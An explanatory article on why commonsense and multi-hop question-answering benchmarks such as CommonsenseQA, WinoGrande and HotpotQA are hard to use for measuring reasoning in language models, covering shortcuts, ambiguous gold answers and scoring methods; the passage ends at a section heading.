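# Why commonsense and multi-hop question-answering benchmarks are hard to use for isolating reasoning quality in language models

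## What do these benchmarks ask, and what would it take to measure reasoning with them?

CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande and HotpotQA are benchmarks for language models, the systems trained on large amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with official answers, and researchers report how many a model gets right. CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande contain short multiple-choice questions about everyday life. HotpotQA contains questions about people, places and works described in Wikipedia, most of which are meant to require facts from two articles. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, where a hop is one step of finding or using a fact.

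All three date from 2018 and 2019, and researchers still use them to test reasoning. *Write Back the Δ* (2026), which proposes a feedback mechanism for language models, lists WinoGrande and HotpotQA among its reasoning benchmarks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports its WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA scores under the heading "Commonsense and reasoning". These scores are hard to interpret as measures of reasoning because a model can answer a question correctly without making the intended inference, or make the inference and still be marked wrong. How this happens depends a good deal on how people wrote the questions. Here, an item is one question together with its options or documents and its official answer, called the gold answer.

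### CommonsenseQA

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *COMMONSENSEQA*, started from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by named relations. It records, for example, that a gambler is capable of losing money. After they dropped vague relations and some other unsuitable entries, 236,208 links remained, across 22 relations. They then grouped the links into threes that shared a starting concept and a relation. In one group, "river" links to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" by the relation of location.

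A paid crowdworker saw the river and its three partners and wrote one question for each partner that only that partner answered correctly. One question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the gold answer is "waterfall". Another asks where to stand to watch the water fall without getting wet, and the gold answer is "bridge". Each question then received two more wrong options, one from ConceptNet and one that the worker made up, for a total of five options. For the cup question, the added options were "pebble" and "mountain".

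The grouping was meant to make word association useless, since a waterfall, a bridge and a valley all go with rivers. For the same reason, workers were told to avoid words that give away the answer, such as "open" in a question whose answer is "door". Two other workers then tried each question, and it was kept if at least one of them chose the gold answer. Of 16,242 questions, 12,247 were kept. Ten people wrote more than 85% of them. Human accuracy was 88.9% on a sample of 100 questions, using the majority vote of five workers on each.

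Talmor and colleagues described the benchmark in their subtitle as targeting commonsense *knowledge*, and did not present it as a pure test of inference. When they marked up 100 questions with the skills a person would need, they found an average of 1.75 skills per question. The most common were knowing that one thing is found near another (41%), that one thing causes another (23%) and that one thing has another as a part (23%). A typical question therefore requires one or two everyday facts, with little chaining between them.

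### WinoGrande

WinoGrande is based on the Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) gives the original example, which Terry Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so it can't determine who "they" are. Hector Levesque, who turned such pairs into a challenge for machines, also wanted them to be "Google-proof", meaning that no statistical association between the words should reveal the answer. Experts wrote the schemas by hand, and for years there were fewer than 300.

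For *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write thousands of Winograd-style problems. To keep the topics varied, each worker took a word from a randomly assigned how-to article and wrote a pair of sentences around it. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs are about two people, others about two objects. In one, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The model fills the blank with one of the two names. The gold answer is Robert, but it changes to Samuel when "more" replaces "less".

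Three more workers checked every question. A question passed if most of them chose the gold answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words right around the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed. A filtering algorithm then removed questions that simple classifiers could answer from statistical patterns, leaving a core of 12,282, of which 1,767 form the test set. The full release adds back most of the filtered-out questions as training material, for a total of 43,972. The filter sometimes removed only one sentence of a pair, so about a third of the core questions are now unpaired. Human accuracy on the test set was 94.0%, based on the majority vote of three workers. This figure and the one for CommonsenseQA probably overstate how accurate a single person would be, since a vote cancels out individual mistakes.

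### HotpotQA

The third benchmark instead gives the model text to read and has it write its own answer. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowdworkers, who read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and wrote a question meant to need both. In most pairs, the opening paragraph of one article links to the other article, whose subject can serve as a bridge between them. One bridge question is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The first hop identifies Thom Yorke, and the second finds his date of birth.

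About a quarter of the pairs came instead from lists of similar things, such as basketball players, and led to comparison questions. Some of these have yes or no as the answer, because such questions can require the reader to use both articles. A reader who has only the Iron Maiden article can tell whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but needs the AC/DC article as well to tell whether the two bands are from the same country.

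Workers also marked what Yang and colleagues call supporting facts, the sentences that determine the answer. The two paragraphs a worker used to write the question are called the gold paragraphs. In the first of two settings, the model receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled together with eight distractor paragraphs, which a search program picked because they share words and word pairs with the question. In the second, the full wiki setting, the model has to find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

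The test questions are a filtered sample of what the workers wrote. Yang and colleagues first put the questions of workers who mostly wrote single-hop ones into the training set, then added those that a 2018 question-answering model could already answer with confidence. The development set and the two test sets, of 7,405 questions each, come from the remaining "hard" questions, which are the ones that model failed on for whatever reason.

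Each answer gets two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match gives a point only if the model's answer is identical to the gold answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's words that are in the model's answer). On 1,000 sampled questions, crowdworkers' answers had an F1 of 91.4 when scored against each other.

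### Knowledge, inference, answer and process

The item about Robert and Samuel requires knowing that school starts at a set hour and that people get ready between waking and leaving. It also requires inferring from the two waking times who has less time. An accuracy score records only the final answer, "Robert", not the process the model actually used to reach it. From here on, "reasoning quality" means how well a model draws conclusions from the information it has, which is separate from how much knowledge it has and whether its final answer is right.

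*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, reserving the word "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps in which the number of steps depends on the problem. Below reasoning it places memorisation, the near-verbatim recall of text, and "comprehension", the use of learned associations. Its example of comprehension is a CommonsenseQA item in which Sammy wants to go where the people are. The options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas", and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right one. Under this definition, many commonsense items would not test reasoning, however a model answered them. The broader definition is fairer to the benchmarks, because a one-step inference about waking times still counts. But the Sammy item can be answered without reasoning under either definition, since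 matching "people" with "populated areas" involves no conclusion about Sammy.

Such a match is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the inference the question was meant to require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which made the term standard, defines shortcuts as rules that do well on ordinary benchmarks and fail when conditions change. It describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, although rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

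Shortcuts are one kind of confound. A confound is anything other than the ability being measured that raises or lowers a score, so what counts as one depends on the ability someone claims to measure. Talmor and colleagues wanted CommonsenseQA to measure commonsense knowledge, so missing knowledge is not a confound for that purpose. Yang and colleagues wanted HotpotQA's full wiki setting to test how well models find and combine evidence, so a failed search is not a confound there either. Both become confounds when someone cites the score as a measure of reasoning quality.

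### Routes through one question

An item that Yang and colleagues print in full shows how much can happen between a question and its score. It asks for the former band of a Mother Love Bone member, identified only as the one who died shortly before "Apple" came out. The gold answer is Malfunkshun. According to one gold paragraph, about the rock band Mother Love Bone, frontman Andrew Wood died days before the planned release of the debut album, "Apple". The other is about *Return to Olympus*, Malfunkshun's only album, which came out after the death of the lead singer, "Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone)".

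The question is meant to be answered in two hops. The first paragraph identifies the dead musician as Wood, and the second places him in Malfunkshun before he joined Mother Love Bone. But a model may also answer from memory, since Wikipedia is a common source of training text. It might recall two separate facts about Wood and combine them, which is an inference over memorised knowledge, or it might recall the whole connection from a training text that stated it.

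A model can also answer the question from one document. The *Return to Olympus* paragraph alone mentions a later member of Mother Love Bone who died, and it names his earlier band. A reader who never saw the other paragraph could not confirm the detail about "Apple" but would have no reason to look further. Finding out how many HotpotQA questions allow this shortcut takes experiments, a topic covered in a later section. The model may also guess. The gold paragraphs name just three bands, and the question rules out Mother Love Bone, so a blind choice between Malfunkshun and Pearl Jam is right half the time. The distractor paragraphs would normally make a correct guess less likely.

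Wrong answers also have several possible causes. In the full wiki setting, the search may miss the *Return to Olympus* paragraph because the question doesn't mention Wood, Malfunkshun or the album. Without that paragraph, even a perfect reasoner can't work out the answer unless it remembers the missing fact. A model given all ten paragraphs may still overlook the five words in brackets that tie Wood to both bands. This is a failure of context aggregation, which means finding the relevant facts in the supplied text and putting them together. The only failure here that is clearly one of reasoning quality is when a model has every fact but draws a bad conclusion, such as answering "Pearl Jam" because a member of Pearl Jam compiled the album's songs.

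The remaining way a model can lose credit is by wording a correct answer differently from the reference. If the reference is "Malfunkshun", a model that reasons well and writes "rock band Malfunkshun" scores zero on exact match. Its precision is one third and its recall is one, so its F1 is 0.5, half the score of an exact match.

The supporting facts give some evidence of how a model reached its answer. Yang and colleagues ask models to name the sentences that support their answer. They multiply the precision of the answer by the precision of the chosen sentences, do the same for recall, and compute a joint F1 from the two products. A right answer with the wrong sentences therefore scores low, which penalizes some lucky guesses. But a high score doesn't show that a model used the sentences it named, because a model that remembers the answer can find sentences to match it.

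### What isolating reasoning would require

Psychologists study abilities that nobody can observe directly, so they developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks, 18.5% of them on reasoning, and found that 53.4% of the articles presented some evidence of construct validity. They recommend measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", and give commonsense reasoning as an example of how hard this can be, because a model's reasoning is difficult to separate from what it already knows. They suggest testing the required knowledge separately and adjusting the score so that a gap in knowledge does not count as a failure to reason.

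In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use the formula M(F) ∧ A → I to express the general point that measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. A modest inference needs only statistical assumptions. If the test questions are a large, fair sample and the model has not trained on them, a model that scores 80% on HotpotQA should correctly answer about 80% of new questions made in the same way. Concluding that the model reasons well requires the much stronger assumptions that right answers come from the intended reasoning and wrong answers from a failure to carry it out. The Malfunkshun item shows how either assumption can be false.

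One way to check those assumptions is to look at correlations between benchmark scores. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, scores on benchmarks for one ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). This is useful but weak evidence against a shared confound. Scores on HotpotQA and a second multi-hop benchmark built on Wikipedia could correlate closely because both benchmarks reward the same memorised facts.

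The psychologist Denny Borsboom proposes a more demanding, causal standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026) discusses this standard in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* but rejects it for language models, arguing that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. He prefers to define an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and tasks, and to test those relations through correlations.

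The objection has force against the first half of Borsboom's condition, but the second half has a practical version that needs no view about inner attributes. Scores should change when the quality of inference changes and stay the same when other things change. Experimenters can test much of this by altering the items. Changing "less" to "more" in the sentence about Robert and Samuel reverses the correct conclusion, so a model that draws that conclusion should switch its answer. Replacing the two names with others doesn't change the inference, so it shouldn't change the score. Replacing the name of Wood's first band with an invented one throughout the paragraphs would prevent the model from relying on memory while still requiring both hops.

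A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let R be the share of items on which a model soundly makes the intended inference, m the share of those items that it gets marked wrong anyway, and g the share of all other items that it gets right by some other route. Its score is then

S = R(1 − m) + (1 − R)g.

The score equals R when m and g are both zero. Otherwise, estimating R from the score requires measuring m and g separately for each model, because models differ in what they remember and how they word their answers. Suppose one model has R = 0.6, m = 0.1 and g = 0.5, and another has R = 0.7, m = 0.2 and g = 0.6. Both score 74%, even though the second reasons soundly on a sixth more items.

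## Do commonsense questions have one right answer without unstated assumptions?

In the formula above, m is the share of soundly reasoned items that a model is still marked wrong on. This can happen when the model and the question writer make different assumptions. Everyday questions leave a good deal unstated. The item about Robert, who woke at nine, and Samuel, who woke at six, has the answer "Robert" only if their schools start at about the same time, which the item doesn't mention. If Robert's classes began at noon and Samuel's at seven, Samuel would have had less time to get ready. Hardly anyone would read it that way, because readers fill the gap with a default, an assumption about what is normally the case, and keep it until they find a reason not to.

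Default assumptions cause a scoring problem when the text allows more than one. Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, give an example from Social IQa, a multiple-choice benchmark about social situations. Robin sees what a mess Aubrey is and changes her into clean clothes, and the model must choose how to describe Robin. "A kind caretaker" fits best if Aubrey is a toddler, but "a reliable friend" fits better if she is an adult who has been sick at a party. A model can reason correctly from either assumption, but only one of the answers is marked correct.

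### The assumptions behind one CommonsenseQA item

CommonsenseQA has similar cases. One item that Palta and colleagues classify as ambiguous asks what you might do "plenty of" when you get together with friends to watch a film. Each of the five options requires a different assumption about the evening.

| Option | What a reader has to assume |
|---|---|
| have fun | The friends enjoy each other's company, and the film isn't a grim one |
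| enjoy stories | The film tells a story, unlike a concert film, and the friends pay attention to it |
| pass time | The friends have an evening to fill, and the film is a way to fill it |
| see what happens | Nobody knows the ending, and "what happens" means the plot |
| interesting | The question wants a description of the evening, although it asks for something people do |

Palta and colleagues regard "have fun", "enjoy stories" and "pass time" as acceptable answers. They object to "see what happens" because it doesn't specify what anyone is seeing, though a reader who takes it to mean the plot could defend it too. Only one option can be the gold answer. "Pass time" is sensible if the group is bored, but whether a model scores for choosing it depends on whether the question writer made the same assumption.

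The way Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA makes such items likely. The gold answer and two of the wrong options have the same relation to the same concept, so only the details of the question can distinguish them. The river question includes such a detail, the upright cup, but the film question does not. The checking stage was also too lenient to catch every such item. Talmor and colleagues wanted questions that could be "easily answered by humans without context", which is possible only when people assume the same context.

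### Rating options one at a time

To find out how common the problem is, Palta and colleagues assumed that the correct option should be the one people find most plausible, and that an option's plausibility shouldn't depend on the other options. They took 125 items from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa and recruited raters on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A rater saw a question with only one of its options and scored that option from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Nobody rated more than one option for the same question, and each of the 1,000 options received five ratings.

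In each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the gold answer for 28 of the 125 items (22.4%). One of these items is about how Ash will feel after making up for a failed test by retaking it. Raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the gold answer.

Palta and colleagues then read all of these "plausibly problematic" items and an equal number of the others, and sorted the faults they found, sometimes several per item. They labeled an item ambiguous if choosing an answer required one or more implicit assumptions, and a semantic mismatch if an option could not be an answer at all, such as "past" for a question about regions of a town. Some questions were incoherent, and some had no good option. Ambiguity and semantic mismatch were the most common faults in the problematic items, while the great majority of the other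 items had no prominent issue.

The definition of "ambiguous" is too wide if taken literally, because the item about Robert and Samuel also requires an implicit assumption and there is nothing wrong with it. The label makes sense only when sensible readers might make different assumptions, as with Aubrey's age. Semantic mismatches are a different problem, since an option like "past" is badly written and no assumption would make it fit.

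Models had trouble with the same items. Palta and colleagues gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, the full questions with all their options. They also asked a new group of people to choose the best option, collecting five votes per item and five more if no option led by at least two.

| Agreement with the gold answer, CommonsenseQA | Problematic items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% |
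| Average of nine models | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| People (majority vote) | 70.4% | 92.6% |

On the problematic items, the percentages correspond to 16 correct answers out of 27 for GPT-4 and 19 for people (one of the 28 items apparently served as an example in the prompt). A gap of three questions is weak evidence of any difference in ability. GPT-4's agreement with the people's vote is more informative. It matched the vote on 20 of the 27 items (74.1%), so at least four of its eleven answers marked wrong were the ones people chose most often.

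Some of the 22.4% is an effect of the method, because an average of only five ratings is unstable. For Ash, four raters gave "relieved" a 4 or 5 and one gave it a 2. If that rater had given it a 5, "relieved" would have tied with "proud". The sample of items is also small, and 28 out of 125 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 30%. All the raters lived in the United States, had English as their main language and held at least an undergraduate degree. A broader group would probably have disagreed more.

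The most serious reason for caution is that people who saw all the options mostly agreed with the benchmarks. Their majority vote matched the gold answer in over 87% of items in each benchmark. But in CommonsenseQA, their majority choice matched the option rated highest by people who saw each option alone in only 77.2% of items. So the change of task accounts for part of the mismatch with the gold answers. The other options help show how a question is meant, and a reader who sees only "pass time" lacks that information. Palta and colleagues' principle that each option can be judged alone is therefore open to dispute. The results suggest that people would contest the gold answer in roughly one item in eight when they see all the options, and in more than one in five when they see each option alone.

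### How far people agree

An automatic check also suggests that commonsense items are unusually unclear. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA items for an unclear question or unclear options, compared with 2.8% of items in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on academic subjects. The flags only mark items for human review, and a small model may misinterpret everyday questions.

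Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, had two researchers, supervised by a senior colleague, review all 1,954 items in Social IQa's development set by hand. They found faults in 576 (29.5%). Of these, 361 had faults of meaning, including questions so vague that several options were equally plausible, actions assigned to the wrong person, and muddled time order. Another 130 had unrealistic or socially odd answers, and 85 had structural defects such as duplicated options. The audit therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of items where different assumptions support different answers.

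Removing the faulty items raised GPT-4's score from 81% to 90%, and that of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, from 80% to 92%. These figures imply that GPT-4 got about 60% of the faulty items right and o1 about half, compared with a third for blind guessing. Palta and colleagues, using a different method on a much smaller Social IQa sample, found a similar gap, with GPT-4 scoring 53.8% on the problematic items and 89.9% on the rest. Part of the rise may be circular, however, because Mousavi and colleagues used odd model answers to help find faulty items, and reviewers who look harder at the items that models fail will tend to remove those items. Mousavi and colleagues also warn against treating the higher scores as evidence of better reasoning, since the models' results on the cleaned items shifted noticeably when GPT-4o reworded the questions without changing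 their meaning.

The same audit found a different kind of unstated assumption in ToMi, a benchmark of short stories in which people move objects. Its questions about an object's location don't specify how exact the answer should be, so a model has to guess. Models sometimes named the correct room when the gold answer was the box or basket inside it. About 30% of the answers scored as wrong had this problem.

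Majority votes hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people judge 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, using a sliding scale for every option. On average, a person's judgement matched the gold answer 69.7% of the time across the benchmarks and 68% of the time on Social IQa. In Palta and colleagues' study, the majority vote matched the gold answer on 89.1% of Social IQa items. The methods differ, but voting alone would produce much of the gap. If five people each have an independent 68% chance of choosing the gold answer, at least three will choose it 81% of the time. Ying and colleagues chose their benchmarks because the tasks were subjective, covering topics such as humour, morality and social support, so their average doesn't apply to CommonsenseQA.

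The largest survey on the subject, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026), does not use gold answers. It collected judgements from 2,046 people in the United States on 4,407 short statements, 581 of them from ConceptNet. Each person read 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. A statement's consensus is 2 × |d − 0.5|, where d is the share of people who agree, so it is zero for an even split and one for unanimity. Its awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view, and its "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean of consensus and awareness. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected most others to agree, so consensus is 0.73, awareness 0.95 and commonsensicality 0.83.

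Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into random halves and computed these scores for each half. The correlation between the halves was just 0.60. They conclude that what seems obvious to a benchmark's designer may not seem obvious to anyone else, and that a model with a high score is similar only to that designer.

That conclusion goes too far for these benchmarks. Each statement had about 23 ratings, so each half had around a dozen, and chance would keep such small samples from matching perfectly. The statements also included 709 aphorisms and 668 lines from political campaign emails. People agreed more on facts than on opinions, by 9.4 points out of 100, and more on the physical world than on social life. A CommonsenseQA item about where to find a waterfall is closer to the kind of statement people agreed on than "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which divided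 the participants almost evenly.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement among raters. One is noise, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, which anyone repairing a benchmark can average out by collecting more ratings. The other is genuine disagreement between people who hold different beliefs about what is obvious, and more ratings will not remove it. Choosing a gold answer by majority vote treats both kinds as error.

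Annotators can still disagree when they are allowed to reject a question. Palta and colleagues recommend offering an option such as "question does not make sense". *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes a dataset whose annotators had that choice and could also answer that none of the options was correct. They rejected 4.7% of the checked examples as meaningless, but their agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.445 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

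### Is filling the gaps the skill itself?

Defenders of these benchmarks can reasonably reply that people never state everything they take for granted, and that someone who needs to be told that schools start in the morning lacks common sense. On this view, a commonsense question should largely test whether readers can work out the missing assumptions, and a question that stated them all would only test logic. The vote among people who saw all the options supports this reply, because it shows that readers can usually work out which situation the question writer had in mind, even when the question is clumsy.

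*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each with a tempting answer that an unstated fact rules out. In one, you need to return a rental car to an agency just across the street and must choose whether to walk or drive. A short distance normally favours walking, but here you have to drive because the car has to get there too, a constraint left out of the question.

Tang tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.4 and 39.7% for the older GPT-4o. In the category of hidden physical constraints, which includes the rental car example, the average was 40%, and GPT-4o got every question wrong. All eight models date from early 2026 or before, and because scores rose 31 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, these results should not be taken as a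 guide to newer models.

The comparisons between categories are unreliable. Tang describes ten runs per question but reports totals out of 300 answers per model, which is three runs of 100 questions. A category of five questions then yields 15 answers per model, so a single answer changes the category score by 6.7 points. Extended thinking appeared to lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on hidden physical constraints by the same amount.

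Tang designed the questions so that any adult would get them right within seconds, but there is also no human baseline. One is needed because some of the "decisive" constraints are themselves default assumptions. One question asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when your internet connection is down, and the gold answer is to call. But someone whose home connection fails can search on a phone with mobile data. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repair. The gold answer is to sail, since the boat must be at the dock, but a boat in need of repair may not be fit to sail, and its owner could sensibly walk over and ask for help. Every model failed three of the questions in every run. Tang calls these shared blind spots in reasoning, but bad gold answers would produce the same pattern, and the questions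 would have to be tested on people to find out which explanation is right.

The defenders' reply therefore holds for the rental car question but not for the one about the film with friends. Both leave out a fact, but readers can infer the one about the car from the goal, because nobody can return a car without bringing it. In the film question, the missing fact is a detail of the evening that the text doesn't determine. Guessing what the question writer had in mind is a real social skill, but it is different from drawing conclusions from the available information, and it favours whoever has seen more of that writer's questions. Since so few people wrote most of CommonsenseQA, a model trained on part of their work can pick up their habits.

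### When an assumption tests reasoning

An unstated assumption is a fair test of reasoning if people supply it independently of one another and the gold answer follows from it. It only adds noise if sensible people supply different assumptions and these lead to different options. One can estimate how much the noise costs. Suppose a share u of the items has k equally reasonable readings, each pointing to a different option, and a perfect reasoner picks a reading at random. Its expected score is

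1 − u(1 − 1/k).

If u is 22.4%, the rate at which single ratings contradicted the gold answer, and k is 2, a perfect reasoner scores about 89%. If u is 13%, roughly the rate at which people's votes contradicted it, a perfect reasoner scores about 93%. These figures are rough because some contested items have faults other than ambiguity. But near the top of the scale, a model that gains a few points may have become better at matching the question writers' preferences without reasoning any better. A later section discusses how this affects comparisons between models.

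Writing the assumption into the question helps to diagnose a wrong answer. If a model answers that you should walk to the rental agency, but switches to driving once the question states that the car must be there, it can reason from the constraint but failed to infer it. That is a real failure on a commonsense test. In the film question, however, the best answer depends on which assumption is added. If the friends had nothing else to do, the best answer is "pass time"; if they love a good plot, it is "enjoy stories". Both assumptions are consistent with the original wording, so the original question doesn't determine which answer is best.

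However, the method needs data from people to show whether readers would make an assumption unprompted, since an odd enough addition can reverse the answer to almost any item, including the one about Robert and Samuel. Palta and colleagues paid $1,052 to collect judgements on 250 items. At that rate, covering all 12,247 questions in CommonsenseQA would cost more than $50,000.

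## Can a model choose the right option because it sounds more likely?

Shortcuts let a model score points without making the intended inference, which raises g in the formula for its score, whereas conflicting assumptions mostly lower the score. Many shortcuts work because the gold answer sounds more likely than the alternatives. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a badly made Winograd item: "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." A reader can work out that "it" is the racecar, since the faster vehicle does the overtaking. But "racecar" and "fast" also tend to appear together in ordinary text, so a model that has learned only this association gets the item right too. Experts tried to keep such items out of the original 273 Winograd schemas, but crowdworkers later found this kind of association in 37 of them.

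An option's wording can make it look likely whether or not it follows from the question, an effect that might be called surface plausibility. One source is association, and another is fluency, because a grammatical option sounds better than a garbled one. The options can also differ in ways that give the answer away, for instance if a person wrote the gold answer and a machine wrote the rest.

### How log-likelihood scoring works

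The effect of surface plausibility depends partly on how researchers get an answer out of a model. They can show it all the options and have it write the letter of one, as in a school exam. Or they can use log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers attach each option to the question in turn, look up the probability of each of its tokens, and count the option with the highest total as the model's answer. They add logarithms rather than multiplying many small numbers:

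log P(option | question) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens).

A token's log probability is never above zero, so an extra token can only lower an option's total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Many researchers therefore divide the total by the number of tokens and compare the averages.

The choice between sum and mean can decide the answer. Take the CommonsenseQA question about where on a river to catch water in an upright cup, and compare the gold answer, "waterfall", with "bridge". Suppose the model splits "waterfall" into two tokens and assigns these invented probabilities:

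| | bridge | waterfall |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the question | 0.06 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Summed log-likelihood | −2.81 | −3.00 |
| Mean log-likelihood per token | −2.81 | −1.50 |
| Probability without the question | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Increase due to the question | 6 times | 50 times |

The same model gets the answer wrong with the summed score and right with the mean. The last two rows show the effect of word frequency. "Bridge" is the more common word, and without the question the model assigns it ten times the probability of "waterfall". The question makes "waterfall" fifty times more likely and "bridge" only six times more likely. The model has therefore captured much of what the question is about, but the summed score still counts its answer as wrong.

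Taking the mean creates its own bias, because it tends to rise with length. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, attribute this to later words in a text being easier to predict than the first ones. They studied HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short passage. In half of its items, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise. Length may not explain the whole gap, since items with a long correct ending may also be easier for other reasons. The summed score and a score adjusted for the number of bytes also varied with length.

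### Answering without the question

The most direct way to look for cues in the options is to remove the question. If the options contain no cues, a model choosing among four should be right about 25% of the time. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four models on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions). They gave each model 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions, and asked it for the letter of the right option. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA 2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above that baseline.

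*HellaSwag* (2019) is particularly exposed because its right endings come from real video captions and how-to articles, while an early version of GPT wrote the wrong ones. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog around outside to give it a bath, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. A filtering procedure kept the wrong endings that fooled the models of the time but not people. Anything that distinguishes human writing from 2018 machine writing can therefore point to the answer. When Balepur and colleagues trained T5, an older and smaller model, on HellaSwag's options alone, it reached 72.1%. The same training on ARC left T5 near the baseline, so the larger models' success on ARC's options probably came from their broader knowledge and not from a pattern in the dataset.

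Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mark up all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set and compared a subsample with human judgements. Gemini found language errors in 24.1% of the correct endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. Much of this gap arises because each set contains three endings. If each wrong ending had an independent 24.1% chance of an error, 56% of the sets would still contain at least one. More seriously, 85.1% of items had at least one utterly implausible wrong ending, such as the advice to choose "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car, which a model can reject without reading the passage.

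Chizhov and colleagues then removed the passages and found that, on average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Replacing the passages with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect. For 18% of the items, all ten models they compared chose the right ending without the passage. They conclude that the passage plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, but a model may use the passage when it is there and arrive at the ending it would have picked anyway. Accuracy is a better guide to how much the passage matters. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 62% with the passage to 47% without it, so it kept about three fifths of its advantage over random guessing.

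The scoring method also affects this result. Without the passages, OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 65% under log-likelihood scoring but 50% when it saw all four endings together and wrote the number of one. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 62% to 70% with the same change, so neither method reliably prevents a model from choosing the right ending from the options alone.

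### What CommonsenseQA's options can give away

Neither team included CommonsenseQA in these tests, but its construction limits how much a model can gain from the options alone. Each of the three grouped concepts is the gold answer to a different question, so nothing about them indicates which is right. The two options added later may stand out, as "pebble" does in a list of places. A model that always spotted both and guessed among the other three would score 33%, against 20% for guessing among all five. The quality check removed about a quarter of the questions and may have slightly upset this balance, but an effect as large as HellaSwag's seems unlikely.

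The wrong options still affect scores when the model can see the question. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* compares scores on 1,000 CommonsenseQA items with the usual five options and with four. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 85.3% with four options and 81.1% with five, and Llama 3 8B scored 78.5% and 76.9%. Some loss is inevitable because a blind guess succeeds less often among five options. If each model knew a fixed share of the answers and guessed at the rest, the extra option would lower Gemma's score by about 1 point and Llama's by about 1.4. Llama's score fell by 1.6 points, close to that prediction. Gemma's fell by 4.2, about four times the predicted loss, so the fifth option must have led it to miss questions it would otherwise have got right. The model is the same in both tests, and its four-option score is no better a measure of reasoning than its five-option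 score.

### Working out the missing question

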